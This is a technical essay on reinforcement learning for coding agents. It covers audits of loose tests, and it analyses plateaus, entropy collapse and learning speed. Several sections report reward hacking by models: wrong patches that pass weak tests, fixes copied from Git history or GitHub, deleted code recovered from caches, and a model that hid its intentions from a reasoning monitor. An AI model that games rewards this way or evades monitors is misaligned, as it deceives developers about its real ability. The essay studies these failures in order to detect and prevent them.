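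One of the tasks in the Arctic-SWE audit comes from Amaranth, a Python toolkit for designing hardware. Python 3.11 renamed a class from EnumMeta to EnumType, and the issue asks Amaranth to do the same with its own class of that name. The task has 20 tests, all of which fail on the old code. The likely reason is that the test file begins by importing EnumType, which does not exist yet, so none of the tests can run. Now consider a patch with a single line:

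EnumType = EnumMeta

The patch makes EnumType a second name for EnumMeta instead of renaming the class. The import works and all 20 tests pass. The standard check on a training task cannot detect the missing rename, because it runs the tests only on the old code and the gold patch.

Some Amaranth users might accept a second name, but a task from the image library Pillow is harder to excuse. The task is to fix a function that should invert an image's colours but crashes on black-and-white images. The only test that determines the reward calls the function and ignores the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged gets the full reward.

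To find out how common this is, Liu and colleagues gave an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B each task's issue, gold patch and tests. The agent wrote wrong patches that a competent programmer might plausibly produce from the issue alone, and ran them through the scorer that sets the training reward. Of 17,861 tasks that had passed the standard check, 5,351 (30%) gave full reward to a wrong patch. The agent also wrote correct patches that work differently from the gold patch, and the audit classed 3,143 tasks (18%) as too restrictive. In one of these, a program's help text leaves out an option. A patch that adds the option to the printed text fails because the test requires the function to return the text instead of printing it.

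The true share could be higher than 30%, because the agent may have missed shortcuts. It could also be lower, because a language model classified which patches were wrong. When the same model was later used to strengthen the 5,351 sets of tests labelled weak, it reclassified 281 of them as not weak.

A loose test does harm only if the model being trained produces patches that exploit it. To check whether this happens, the team had the agent tighten the tests on the loose tasks without changing the issue, code or gold patch. They then trained one model on 4,889 of these tasks with the original tests and another on the same tasks with the stronger tests. By step 250, the model with the original tests had solved 40.9% of the tasks in all eight attempts of a group, compared with 29.0% for the model with the stronger tests. But on Verified, the model with the stronger tests reached 59.1% at step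 200, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

Snowflake goes too far in describing the gap between 40.9% and 29.0% as "mastery that was never real". Stronger tests can also make a task harder for an honest attempt, and the two models developed differently during training, so the gap does not come from scoring the same patches under both sets of tests. *Arctic-SWE* acknowledges the second problem in its appendix. The held-out result is better evidence because the tasks were identical and the model trained with stronger tests scored higher at every matched checkpoint, although most of the project's comparisons rest on a single run for each condition.

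Another pair of runs shows why the share of mastered tasks is a poor guide to the held-out score. The team compared training on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit with training on 7,500 that had mostly failed it, matched for source. The audited tasks led to a higher score on Verified at all five checkpoints, by 1.3 to 7.5 points. The model also mastered more of them, with 35.3% retired by step 250 against 23.8% of the other set. Better data therefore improved the held-out score in both experiments, but it lowered the share of mastered tasks in one and raised it in the other. The share probably rose here because the rejected set contained many tasks on which an honest attempt could hardly succeed. The Qwen Team similarly found in its own data that defective tasks were much more common among those its model never solved.

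### Looking up the answer

A patch that fixes the bug can still be poor evidence of ability, because the model may have found an existing fix instead of debugging. The training tasks come from public repositories whose maintainers have already fixed the bug. Researchers count using that fix as reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. The fix is often easiest to find in the repository's own history. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, stores every change, and many task images contain the full record, including changes made after the bug report. A model can then find the fix with a single command and no internet connection.

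In a 9B run where Liu and colleagues had not removed the later history, the share of rollouts using a Git command that reached past the task's starting point rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The trick added 0.30 to mean reward. The training method makes such growth almost inevitable. If one rollout in a group of eight reads the fix and passes, while the other seven try to debug the code and fail, the update strongly reinforces what the successful rollout did, including its use of the Git command. A few more rollouts then use the command at the next step.

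When a model learns in training to find fixes in a repository's later history, its training reward rises, but its held-out solve rate does not follow if the held-out sandboxes block access to that history. The current images of SWE-bench Verified no longer contain the later history, so a model would gain nothing on that benchmark by looking for it. The images of SWE-bench Pro still contain it, and a developer who tests on them without removing it could see both curves rise because the model is looking up the fixes.

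Copying a fix is only one form of reward hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes coding tasks in which the model had to make all the tests for a partly written program pass. During training, the model found two ways to cheat that came to affect nearly all the training environments. Each kind of cheating became less frequent only after staff noticed it and fixed the environments by hand.

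Cursor had similar trouble with Composer 2.5. For some of its synthetic tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to reimplement the feature. Traces of the deleted code sometimes remain in leftover files. In one case the model worked out the format of a leftover cache and recovered the definition of a deleted function from it. Cursor says the workarounds became more sophisticated as the model became more capable, which suggests that an environment that is safe for one checkpoint can be exploited by a later one.

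Other developers have measured how often this happened before they added defences. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), between 4.6% and 20.5% of cases involved reading the Git history, and between 2.4% and 19.4% involved editing the test files. An audit in *Avalon-M1* (2026) found 60 environments that gave the model the reference answer in some form, often inside an error message or a tool's output. Blocking one way of getting the answer may not be enough. After the same team cleaned the Git history of one collection, the model fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions.

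A high held-out score may partly reflect copied solutions. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied existing solutions both in training and in its evaluations, including SWE-bench Verified. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), Naman Jain of Cursor measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro by removing the Git history and blocking most internet access. The score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score for Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

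The frequency of cheating is a poor estimate of how many points it adds, because a model that looks up a fix may well have been able to write one. An audit of 731 Opus 4.8 attempts found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55 points of its score. Sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points, so if sealing did not interfere with the model in other ways, it could solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. With open sandboxes, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 39 of 60 attempts at Pro tasks and used a shortcut in 19 of those successes. With the sandboxes sealed, it succeeded 30 times.

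Preventing the shortcuts in training can also improve the model. The Qwen Team added a filter for bad tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour, then measured success on three versions of SWE-bench. Success through hacking fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while clean success rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both are shares of the same attempts, total success fell from about 69% to 61%, so the model would have looked worse to anyone who tracked only the total.

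### Checks that separate the explanations

More than one of these causes can be present in the same run, so a developer needs measurements that each cause affects differently. One useful measurement is the solve rate on a fixed cohort of a few hundred training tasks. The developer chooses these tasks before the run and scores the model on all of them at every checkpoint with the same settings, including any that have since been dropped from training.

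| What happens during the run | Reward on current training tasks | Fixed cohort of training tasks | Held-out tasks in sealed sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks get harder, model stays the same | Falls | Stays level | Stays level |
| Model forgets retired tasks | No direct effect | Falls | May fall |
| Model learns to satisfy loose tests | Rises | Rises | Rises less, or not at all |
| Model learns to look up fixes | Rises | Rises | Little change |

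The cohort's tasks never change, so a changing task mix doesn't affect its solve rate. But the cohort has to be large enough, and its average can stay level if the model forgets some tasks while it learns others. Re-scoring the retired tasks separately avoids this problem. This requires two checkpoints, as in the Arctic-SWE test, because a single low score could mean either that the model has forgotten the tasks or that it never mastered them. Snowflake recommends continuing to recheck retired tasks during long runs that use retirement.

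Neither of these checks detects loose tests, since a wrong patch that passes in training will pass in the cohort too. Detecting them requires writing wrong patches on purpose and running the tests on them. In one Arctic-SWE task, the program doccmd has to search directories for documentation files. A wrong patch that always looked for the same two file extensions, whatever the user had configured, passed the original tests. The strengthening agent added four tests, including one that sets up a different extension, and the same kind of patch then failed. The team had confirmed that strengthened tests reject wrong patches on only 20 tasks. For most of its strengthened tests, it has shown only that they still accept the gold patch and reject the old code. The check also needs correct patches that differ from the gold patch, because stricter tests may reject them and so replace false positives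 with false negatives.

The same idea works for leaks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, describes an agent that attacks each environment before training starts. The agent found many routes to the answer that the team had not seen in training and had not covered in its existing clean-up.

Inspection in advance will miss some leaks, so developers also read transcripts of the rollouts, usually with the help of another model. Jain gave the auditor the issue and the whole attempt but not whether the attempt had passed, so the result could not bias its verdict. OpenAI found that a monitor catches far more cheating when it can read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But training against the monitor soon makes it ineffective. When OpenAI lowered the reward for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model kept cheating and learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning.

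Simple counts of a model's actions can also help detect when it is exploiting the reward. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this because it was tracking how often the model edited code, and it then changed the reward.

However, a suspicious command does not prove cheating. In training environments that the Qwen Team had already cleaned, 21% of rollouts still searched the repository's history, but they succeeded slightly less often than average, at 57% against 60%. Human programmers also have good reasons to search the history. Rollouts that retrieved a ready-made solution were rarer, at 4%, and succeeded 72% of the time. How much a behaviour distorts the reward depends on how often it occurs and how much more often rollouts with that behaviour succeed. The most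 direct way to measure the distortion is to run the same checkpoint again with the behaviour blocked.

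## What a flat curve can mean

Suppose a developer has repaired the tests and sealed the sandboxes, and the held-out solve rate stops rising. The model may have learned all it can, but a fault in the training or a shortage of suitable tasks can also flatten the curve.

### How flat is flat

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the measured curve changes by no more than its measurement error. One run by Liu and colleagues, which trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,606 unaltered R2E-Gym tasks, contains a typical plateau. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to about 60% in 200 steps and stayed near 60% until step 440, with a peak of 62.0% at step 340. A score on Verified varies by about 1.5 points between repeated runs, so an average of four attempts varies by about 0.75. The peak is two points above its neighbours, but it may well be luck because it was picked out for being the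 highest.

Whether a stretch counts as a plateau depends on how precisely the developer measures it. If a model gains four points over 200 steps, and the developer measures it with one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so the curve looks flat. With four attempts at each of 500 tasks, the same gain is nearly four times the noise from repeated attempts. Reporting a plateau as a range, such as "between −2 and +2 points over 200 steps", is therefore more informative than calling the curve flat.

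### No mixed groups left

The usual update learns only from mixed groups, in which some rollouts pass and others fail. If the model solves a task with probability p and a group has G rollouts, all of them pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. So

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this gives the following chances.

| Chance of solving the task | Chance of a mixed group |
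|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% |
| 2% or 98% | 14.9% |
| 8.3% or 91.7% | 50% |
| 20% or 80% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 99.2% |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) uses the 8.3% in the table as a threshold, because below it most groups of eight give no gradient. Larger groups are more often mixed, but they also use more rollouts. At a 1% chance of success, a group of 64 is mixed 47% of the time, so each mixed group takes an average of 135 rollouts, compared with 104 for groups of eight.

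The average solve rate doesn't show how many groups are mixed. The consistent model and the coin-flip model described earlier both score 50%, but the consistent model never produces a mixed group and the coin-flip model almost always does. Training tends to make a coin-flip model more like the consistent one. It raises the solve rate on tasks the model sometimes solves until the model always solves them, while tasks it never solves stay at zero. The curve then flattens because too few tasks remain that the model solves only some of the time.

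A developer can detect this by logging how many groups fail completely, how many pass completely and how many are mixed. The run needs harder tasks if most groups pass, and easier tasks or a way to get the first successes if most fail. Choosing tasks this way can raise the level at which a curve flattens. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently removed each problem once the model had solved it in at least 90% of attempts, which raised the final level they projected for the run. Their training runs used mostly mathematics problems.

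### Tasks that only look impossible

Developers also remove tasks that the model seems unable to solve, but a group of eight rollouts is too few to identify these tasks reliably. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, all eight rollouts will fail in 85% of groups. Even after three groups, or 24 rollouts, there is a 62% chance that the model has never solved the task.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied how reliable such difficulty labels are. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,023 mathematics problems and labelled a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. They then compared the labels from independent evaluations, measuring agreement as the number of problems labelled hard in both evaluations divided by the number labelled hard in at least one.

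| Attempts per problem | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 242 | 0.90 |

The last row extrapolates beyond the 128 attempts that the team used to fit its statistical model. Within that range, the team predicted the results for 40 and 64 attempts before measuring them, and both results fell inside the stated intervals, slightly above the predicted values.

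Most of the disagreement between separately trained models comes from luck in sampling. When Chakma and colleagues evaluated one checkpoint twice, with 32 attempts per problem, the two evaluations showed about 81% as much disagreement as separately trained models did. "No reward" labels were also misleading. An earlier selection rule had excluded 218 problems because they earned no reward in training, but the model solved 116 of them at least once when given 128 attempts.

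The team also retested a set of problems that an earlier paper, by Yulin Chen, He He and Chen Zhao, had called unlearnable. Average reward on them rose by 4.2 points per 100 training steps, compared with 11.2 points for problems in the learnable group. If the curve is short or noisy, progress that slow could easily look flat.

These figures come from a tiny model on mathematics problems, and they depend on how many problems lie near the 10% threshold. Software tasks would need their own measurement, which would take much more compute. Making 242 attempts at each of 7,500 tasks would take 1.8 million rollouts, about 28 times as many as 500 steps of the main Arctic-SWE run. Bad labels do not necessarily ruin a run, however. Chakma and colleagues compared two selection rules that removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal. The resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy,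 although the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. Rough labels may be good enough for choosing tasks, but they are weak evidence that the tasks left at a plateau are beyond the model.

### Learning cancelled by forgetting

Once forgetting has caught up with learning, the curve goes flat, and Liu and colleagues derive the level at which this happens. Let q be the share of solvable tasks that the model has mastered. In each period of training it learns a fraction g of the tasks it has not mastered and loses a fraction d of those it has:

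change in q = g(1 − q) − dq

The curve goes flat when gains equal losses, so g(1 − q) = dq, which gives

q = g / (g + d)

If g is 0.20 and d is 0.05, the ceiling is 80%. With 100 tasks, the model has mastered 80 at the ceiling. It then learns a fifth of the other 20 and loses a twentieth of the 80, so it gains four tasks and loses four. Doubling g or halving d would raise the ceiling to 89%. Doubling both, as a larger learning rate might, would leave the ceiling at 80% but make the curve reach it sooner.

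Such a leak also lowers the reward on a larger training set. If the solvable tasks make up 60% of the set, a 20% shortfall on them reduces the average reward by at least 12 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor a larger model removes the ceiling. That seems too strong for larger models. The derivation assumes that changing the model doesn't greatly alter the rates of learning and forgetting, but their 9B model forgot almost nothing under settings that made the 4B model forget a good deal.

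A developer can recognise this kind of plateau by comparing which tasks the model solves at successive checkpoints. If learning and forgetting cancel out, the list of solved tasks changes more between checkpoints than between repeated tests of the same checkpoint. If the run has no mixed groups left, the list should hardly change.

### A stress test on 160 tasks

In supervised training, developers can check their code by training a model to memorise a small set of examples. If the model can't, something is broken. Liu and colleagues built an equivalent check for reinforcement learning. They chose 160 R2E-Gym tasks that Qwen3.5-4B had solved at least once in four attempts, and trained on those alone for up to 230 epochs (passes through the tasks, each about five updates). Since the model could already solve every task sometimes, a sound recipe should bring the reward close to 100%.

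The team began with two public recipes, a synchronous one from SkyRL and an asynchronous one from Prime-RL. Both reached about 70%, but neither held that level reliably. The team then fixed the training one part at a time.

| Recipe | Reward on the 160 tasks | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Prime-RL | about 70% | collapsed by epoch 11 |
| SkyRL | about 70% | fell to 36.2% at update 29, recovered within two updates |
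| With gated reward | 74.5% | began to collapse at epoch 42 |
| With a check of the raw output as well | about 80%, peak 87.3% | did not collapse |
| Full recipe, with system repairs | 93.0% in epochs 100–150, 95.8% in epochs 200–230 | no fall of more than 16 points between updates |

When the model writes a malformed command, many harnesses explain the error and let it carry on. If the rollout then passes the tests, the update reinforces the malformed command along with everything else. The gated reward addressed this by ending a rollout with zero reward if the model wrote an invalid command, repeated a command, or ran out of turns or tokens. The model also had to submit its work explicitly.

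Some malformed output still earned reward because the software that reads the model's commands silently repairs them. The team wrote 13 malformed turns to test this, and the gated recipe executed six. One turn gave the same parameter twice. Every public parser of that command format kept the second value, so a command that deletes a directory ran instead of one that lists files. The next fix checked the raw tokens and rejected all 13.

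The remaining fixes were to the training infrastructure. Because of rounding differences, the machines that generate rollouts and those that update the weights had assigned different probabilities to the same token, so the team raised the numerical precision of the sensitive parts. It also recomputed the model's stored intermediate results after every weight update, since the old ones no longer matched the new weights. Finally, it spread requests more evenly across machines. One machine had been handling 186 requests while the others had eight each, which left many rollouts too old to use. When the team made this change at step 200 of one run, the number of rollouts discarded for age fell from 27 per update to 0.8.

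The same model levelled off at 74.5%, 80% and 95.8% on the same tasks, depending on the recipe, so neither of the lower levels was the model's limit. In the formula, a ceiling of 80% means that the loss rate is a quarter of the learning rate, and a ceiling of 95.8% means that it is about a twenty-third.

The system repairs alone were not enough, since the Prime-RL recipe and the gated recipe still collapsed with them in place. It is also puzzling that a rerun labelled as the raw-output check, with the repairs, stayed below 60%, because the full recipe is supposed to be that same combination. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference where they report it. The test measures reward on memorised tasks, so 95.8% indicates sound training but does not measure skill on new bugs.

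### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability. Training should lower entropy somewhat, because a model that has learned to fix a bug gives less probability to alternatives. Entropy collapse occurs when the model's outputs lose so much variety that it stops trying new approaches. All eight rollouts in a group then follow nearly the same plan, so they all fail if the plan is wrong.

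In *SWE-1.7*, Cognition's post about its coding model of the same name, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) describe strong models that stop exploring and whose reward goes flat within a few hundred steps. They trace part of the problem to the softmax, the function that turns the model's raw token scores, called logits, into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

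Take three tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and suppose that the model picks the third in a rollout that fails. The update makes that token less likely. To do so it changes each logit in proportion to the advantage times the gradient of log p₃, and that gradient is

(−p₁, −p₂, p₁ + p₂) = (−0.60, −0.39, +0.99)

A failed rollout has a negative advantage, so the signs reverse. The update lowers the third logit and raises the other two, the first more than the second because p₁ is larger than p₂. With an advantage of −1 and an exaggerated step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.65, 0.34 and 0.002, and the entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.66. The update widened the gap between the first and second tokens even though the rollout contained no evidence that the first was better.

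In a successful rollout, the same rare token would narrow the gap. The argument therefore also depends on Pan and colleagues' claim that very unlikely tokens often belong to rollouts that have already gone wrong and will probably earn little reward. If so, the sharpening outweighs the flattening.

Their remedy is top-p sampling. The sampler ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and picks only from that set. With a threshold of 0.95, it would keep only the first two tokens in the example, so the third could not cause such an update. Pan and colleagues report that top-p sampling contributes significantly to preventing collapse.

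The update must then account for the filter, or training can deteriorate, as it did for Golubev and colleagues. Developers can also preserve variety without top-p. Liu and colleagues sampled from the full vocabulary in training and still reported healthy entropy in their stress test. Many developers let the update raise a token's probability further than it can lower it, as in the Nebius run. Khatri and colleagues call such uneven limits a default defence against entropy collapse.

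A collapse may not show up in average entropy. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) argue, from experiments on mathematics, that collapse comes from premature overconfidence at a few critical decision points, and their method restrains only about 5% of the tokens. In a bug fix, a critical decision might be which file to suspect. A model could always suspect the same file but still vary the wording of its reasoning, which would keep average entropy high.

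It is therefore useful to count strategies as well as tokens. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort responses to 240 questions by basic strategy. Training on mathematics reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest falls on coding questions. On one coding question, the original model used three strategies in 16 responses, and the trained model used one of the three all 16 times. This narrowing isn't harmful if the remaining strategy works. The warning sign is a group that fails the same way eight times, along with a pass@k that drops towards pass@1.

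The loss of variety can begin before reinforcement learning. Developers often train a model to imitate examples first, then start reinforcement learning from the checkpoint with the highest score. Aphale and Liu warn that this can select the worst starting point, because too much imitation raises pass@1 while concentrating probability on a single continuation.

### Tests, length caps and capacity

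If 10% of the tasks have tests that reject every reasonable patch, the solve rate cannot exceed 90%. Tests can also be unstable. If they fail at random in one run out of ten and the model always writes a correct patch, all eight rollouts in a group pass only 43% of the time. The other 57% of groups contain both passes and failures, so the update discourages correct rollouts that happened to fail. A developer who saw these mixed groups in the log could wrongly conclude that the model still had plenty to learn. A developer can find both problems by scoring the gold patch many times, along with correct patches that work differently.

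The length cap holds the curve down if the unsolved tasks need more tokens or turns than it allows. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on a response from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. The model improved more slowly at first but eventually overtook the one with the shorter limit. A developer can count the failures that end at the cap, then rerun the same checkpoint with a higher cap. If the solve rate rises without further training, the cap was partly responsible for the flat curve. Swings in rollout length can also disturb a run. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that they often destabilised training before the company found a way to control them.

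The remaining explanation is the model's capacity, which is hard to establish with any single measurement. The best evidence is a larger model that keeps improving when trained on the same tasks with the same settings. Khatri and colleagues trained a model much larger than their usual one of eight billion parameters. It passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the training compute and levelled off much higher. This evidence is imperfect because the larger model also has more knowledge from its earlier training.

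| Cause | What a developer would see | What to change as a test |
|---|---|---|
| No mixed groups left | Nearly every group passes or fails completely | Add tasks that the model sometimes solves |
| Entropy collapse | Rollouts on a task are near copies | Return to an earlier checkpoint and preserve variety |
| Forgetting | The list of solved tasks keeps changing | Bring mastered tasks back into training |
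| Wrong or unstable tests | Correct patches fail, always or at random | Repair the tests and score the same patches again |
| Length cap | Many failures end at the cap | Raise the cap for the same checkpoint |
| Capacity | None of the above explains the plateau | Train a larger model on the same tasks |

The causes can occur together. Entropy collapse, for example, also leaves fewer groups with mixed rewards, because identical attempts tend to get identical rewards. Adding new tasks might then make the curve rise again briefly without fixing the entropy collapse.

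### Is there a ceiling on post-training?

Post-training is all the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, including reinforcement learning. Developers disagree about how much a second company can improve a model that has already had a lot of post-training. Pan and colleagues say their results "challenge the idea of a 'post-training ceiling'". They started from Kimi K2.7, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and still obtained large gains.

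| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% |

SWE-2.1, announced in November 2026, gives a closer comparison. Cognition trained both SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 from Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning alone. From SWE-2 to SWE-2.1, scores rose from 24.1% to 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0 and from 24.2% to 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1. If these figures are right, SWE-2 was far below the limit of what training could achieve with Kimi K3.

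Cognition has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it sells access to these models and both posts are product launches. It also created FrontierCode, and Pan and colleagues say that the company's principles of good software engineering shaped both the benchmark and the training of SWE-1.7. SWE-1.7's advantage over Kimi K2.7 Code is largest on that benchmark. SWE-2.1 shows a similar pattern against Kimi K3.1, a newer model than the one it started from. It scores higher on FrontierCode 2.0 (41.3% against 19.9%) but lower on Terminal-Bench 4.1 (50.0% against 59.7%). Some of the gain may therefore come from specialising in the kind of work that Cognition chose to reward, but probably not all of it, because SWE-2.1 also doubled SWE-2's score on Terminal-Bench.

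Between the two runs, Cognition added tasks in areas from science to cybersecurity, introduced its control of rollout length and trained stably for much longer, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. It is good evidence that an already trained model can still have much to gain, but SWE-2 may still have reached a ceiling if Cognition had kept its original tasks and recipe.

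### Reading a ceiling from a fitted curve

Khatri and colleagues tried to measure such ceilings. They spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on training runs and fitted each curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises and then levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the solve rate after training compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. The team measured the solve rate every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems.

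The fitted ceiling, A, depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Larger batches, longer responses and a larger model also raised it. Many other choices mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. For their best recipe, the team fitted a curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run and extrapolated it to 100,000, and the actual results stayed close to the prediction. From three repeats of that recipe, they estimated the error in A at about ±0.02.

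That precision requires a long curve that has already begun to bend. Suppose a run starts at 52%, B equals 1, and compute is measured in training steps. The curve could have a ceiling of 70% and a midpoint at step 100, or a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint at step 211.

| Step | Ceiling of 70% | Ceiling of 80% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.0% | 57.4% | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 61.0% | 61.0% | 0.0 points |
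| 200 | 64.0% | 65.6% | 1.6 points |
| 400 | 66.4% | 70.3% | 3.9 points |

The curves stay less than one point apart up to step 100, and that gap is smaller than the error of most measurements on 500 tasks. A developer who stopped there could not tell whether the run was heading for 70% or 80%. At step 400 the curves are four points apart, a difference that careful measurement could detect.

The choice of formula adds another uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues fitted two runs of Qwen3-14B-Base with both the sigmoid and a log-linear curve, which has no ceiling and rises by the same number of points with every doubling of compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. When the team continued the runs to step 350, the one on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the one on mathematics and code levelled off, more as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts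 for individual coding benchmarks were less reliable than those for mathematics.

The coding tasks in these studies are also short problems that the model answers in one response. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn training to future work. In the stress test, forgotten tasks, malformed commands and outdated rollouts produced the false ceilings during that kind of training.

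## Why a flat curve can suddenly rise

Some training curves stay flat for hundreds of steps and then climb steeply. Either the model has learned something that lets it solve many more tasks, or the developer has changed how it runs or scores the attempts. These can look the same on a chart, but a developer can tell them apart by re-evaluating a checkpoint from before the rise under the conditions used afterwards. If the old checkpoint reaches the new level, the rise came from the changed conditions rather than from learning.

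### The learning speed of a single task

Reinforcement learning can produce a long flat stretch and then a sharp rise even when the developer changes nothing. The simplest case is one task that the model solves with probability p, where training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of success:

θ = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 at a 50% chance of success, −2.2 at 10% and −6.9 at 0.1%. A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. The plain policy gradient, the rule that GRPO builds on, changes θ in proportion to its effect on the average reward, which is again p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the learning speed:

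dp/dt = p(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, both factors are small. The model rarely succeeds, so it has little to learn from, and raising the log-odds barely raises the probability. A task with a tenth of the success probability therefore improves about a hundred times more slowly.

Integration gives the time needed to get from one probability to another. If "odds" stands for p/(1 − p), the time is the change in

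odds − 1/odds + 2 ln(odds)

Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 10% takes about 1,000 units of time, while raising it from 10% to 90% takes about 27. Half of the 1,000 units pass before it reaches 0.2%. A developer who runs 100 attempts per checkpoint would usually see no successes during that half.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a very large group. The speed becomes (p(1 − p))^(3/2), and the two stretches take about 58 and 11 units. The plateau is shorter because the division magnifies rare successes.

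Groups used in practice are too small to get the full benefit of dividing by the standard deviation. At a 0.1% chance of success, the true standard deviation is about 0.03, so dividing by it would multiply the update by 32. But a group of eight with one success has a standard deviation of 0.33, no matter how rare such groups are, so the division multiplies the update by only three. Averaging over all possible groups of eight gives about 380 units for the first stretch and 13 for the second.

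| Training rule | From 0.1% to 10% | From 10% to 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1,000 | 27 | 38 |
| Divided by standard deviation, very large groups | 58 | 11 | 5 |
| Divided by standard deviation, groups of eight | 380 | 13 | 30 |
| Imitation of a correct solution | 5 | 13 | 0.4 |

The ratios are more meaningful than the times because the size of a time unit depends on the learning rate, which a developer would set differently for each rule. The plateau occurs because the model has to find a success before it can learn from one. In the last row, the model imitates a supplied solution instead, which removes one factor of p from the speed.

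### Checking the formula

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived the learning speed for a small problem with two tasks and two possible actions. For the first task it is

2p₁²(1 − p₁)² − p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)

The first term is the single-task formula, doubled because two adjustable numbers affect each task in their set-up. The second term represents interference, which occurs because the tasks share one of those numbers and pull it in opposite directions. If the model solves one task 1% of the time and the other 50% of the time, the first term is about 0.0002 and the second about 0.0025. Because interference is larger, the model gets worse at the harder task while it learns the easier one, and can recover only later. With eight tasks, most curves looked like staircases, and each plateau lasted far longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues found no plateaus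 when they trained the same system by supervised learning.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) reaches a similar result for language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on a mixture of tasks of different lengths. If each length is much harder than the one before, reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to mastery. The paper also notes that before the model can solve the long tasks properly, most of its successes are lucky guesses that reach the right answer despite mistakes, and updates based on them are mostly noise. The first successes may therefore teach the model less than the single-task formula assumes.

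The formula also describes only the average update, so it leaves out luck. It assumes small steps and a chance of success, p, above zero. If p is exactly zero, the speed is zero and the model never improves on the task.

The least realistic assumption is that training on other tasks doesn't help the model with this one. At the start of the main Arctic-SWE run, which drew 16 of 7,500 tasks per step, each task came up about once every 470 steps. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, only about one group of eight attempts in 125 contains a success, so the first success would take about 59,000 steps on average. The run lasted about 500 steps. If the solve rate on a task that hard rises in a run like this, the model has almost certainly learned something useful from other tasks.

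### Thirty steps in a row

A solve rate can also rise steeply when the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a repair requires thirty steps to succeed, each independently of the others. The chance of solving the task is then the reliability of one step raised to the thirtieth power.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all thirty |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
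| 99% | 74% |

An improvement in reliability from 80% to 90% would barely show on a chart of solve rates, while the last four points of reliability add 53 points to the solve rate. A developer could see the early progress by measuring something smaller, such as how often the model opens the right file.

The calculation exaggerates the effect because coding agents can notice a wrong edit and undo it. Their success depends on how often a mistake goes uncorrected, and a model that learns to run its own tests may lower that rate across many steps at once. The table also doesn't show how fast reliability improves, which depends on the training.

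### Why averages usually rise smoothly

A benchmark score averages results over hundreds of tasks, and their success rates are unlikely to start rising quickly at the same time. Under the plain policy gradient, a task that starts at a 10% chance of success reaches 50% after about 13 units of time. A task that starts at 1% takes about 108 units, one at 0.1% about 1,010, and one at 0.01% about 10,000.

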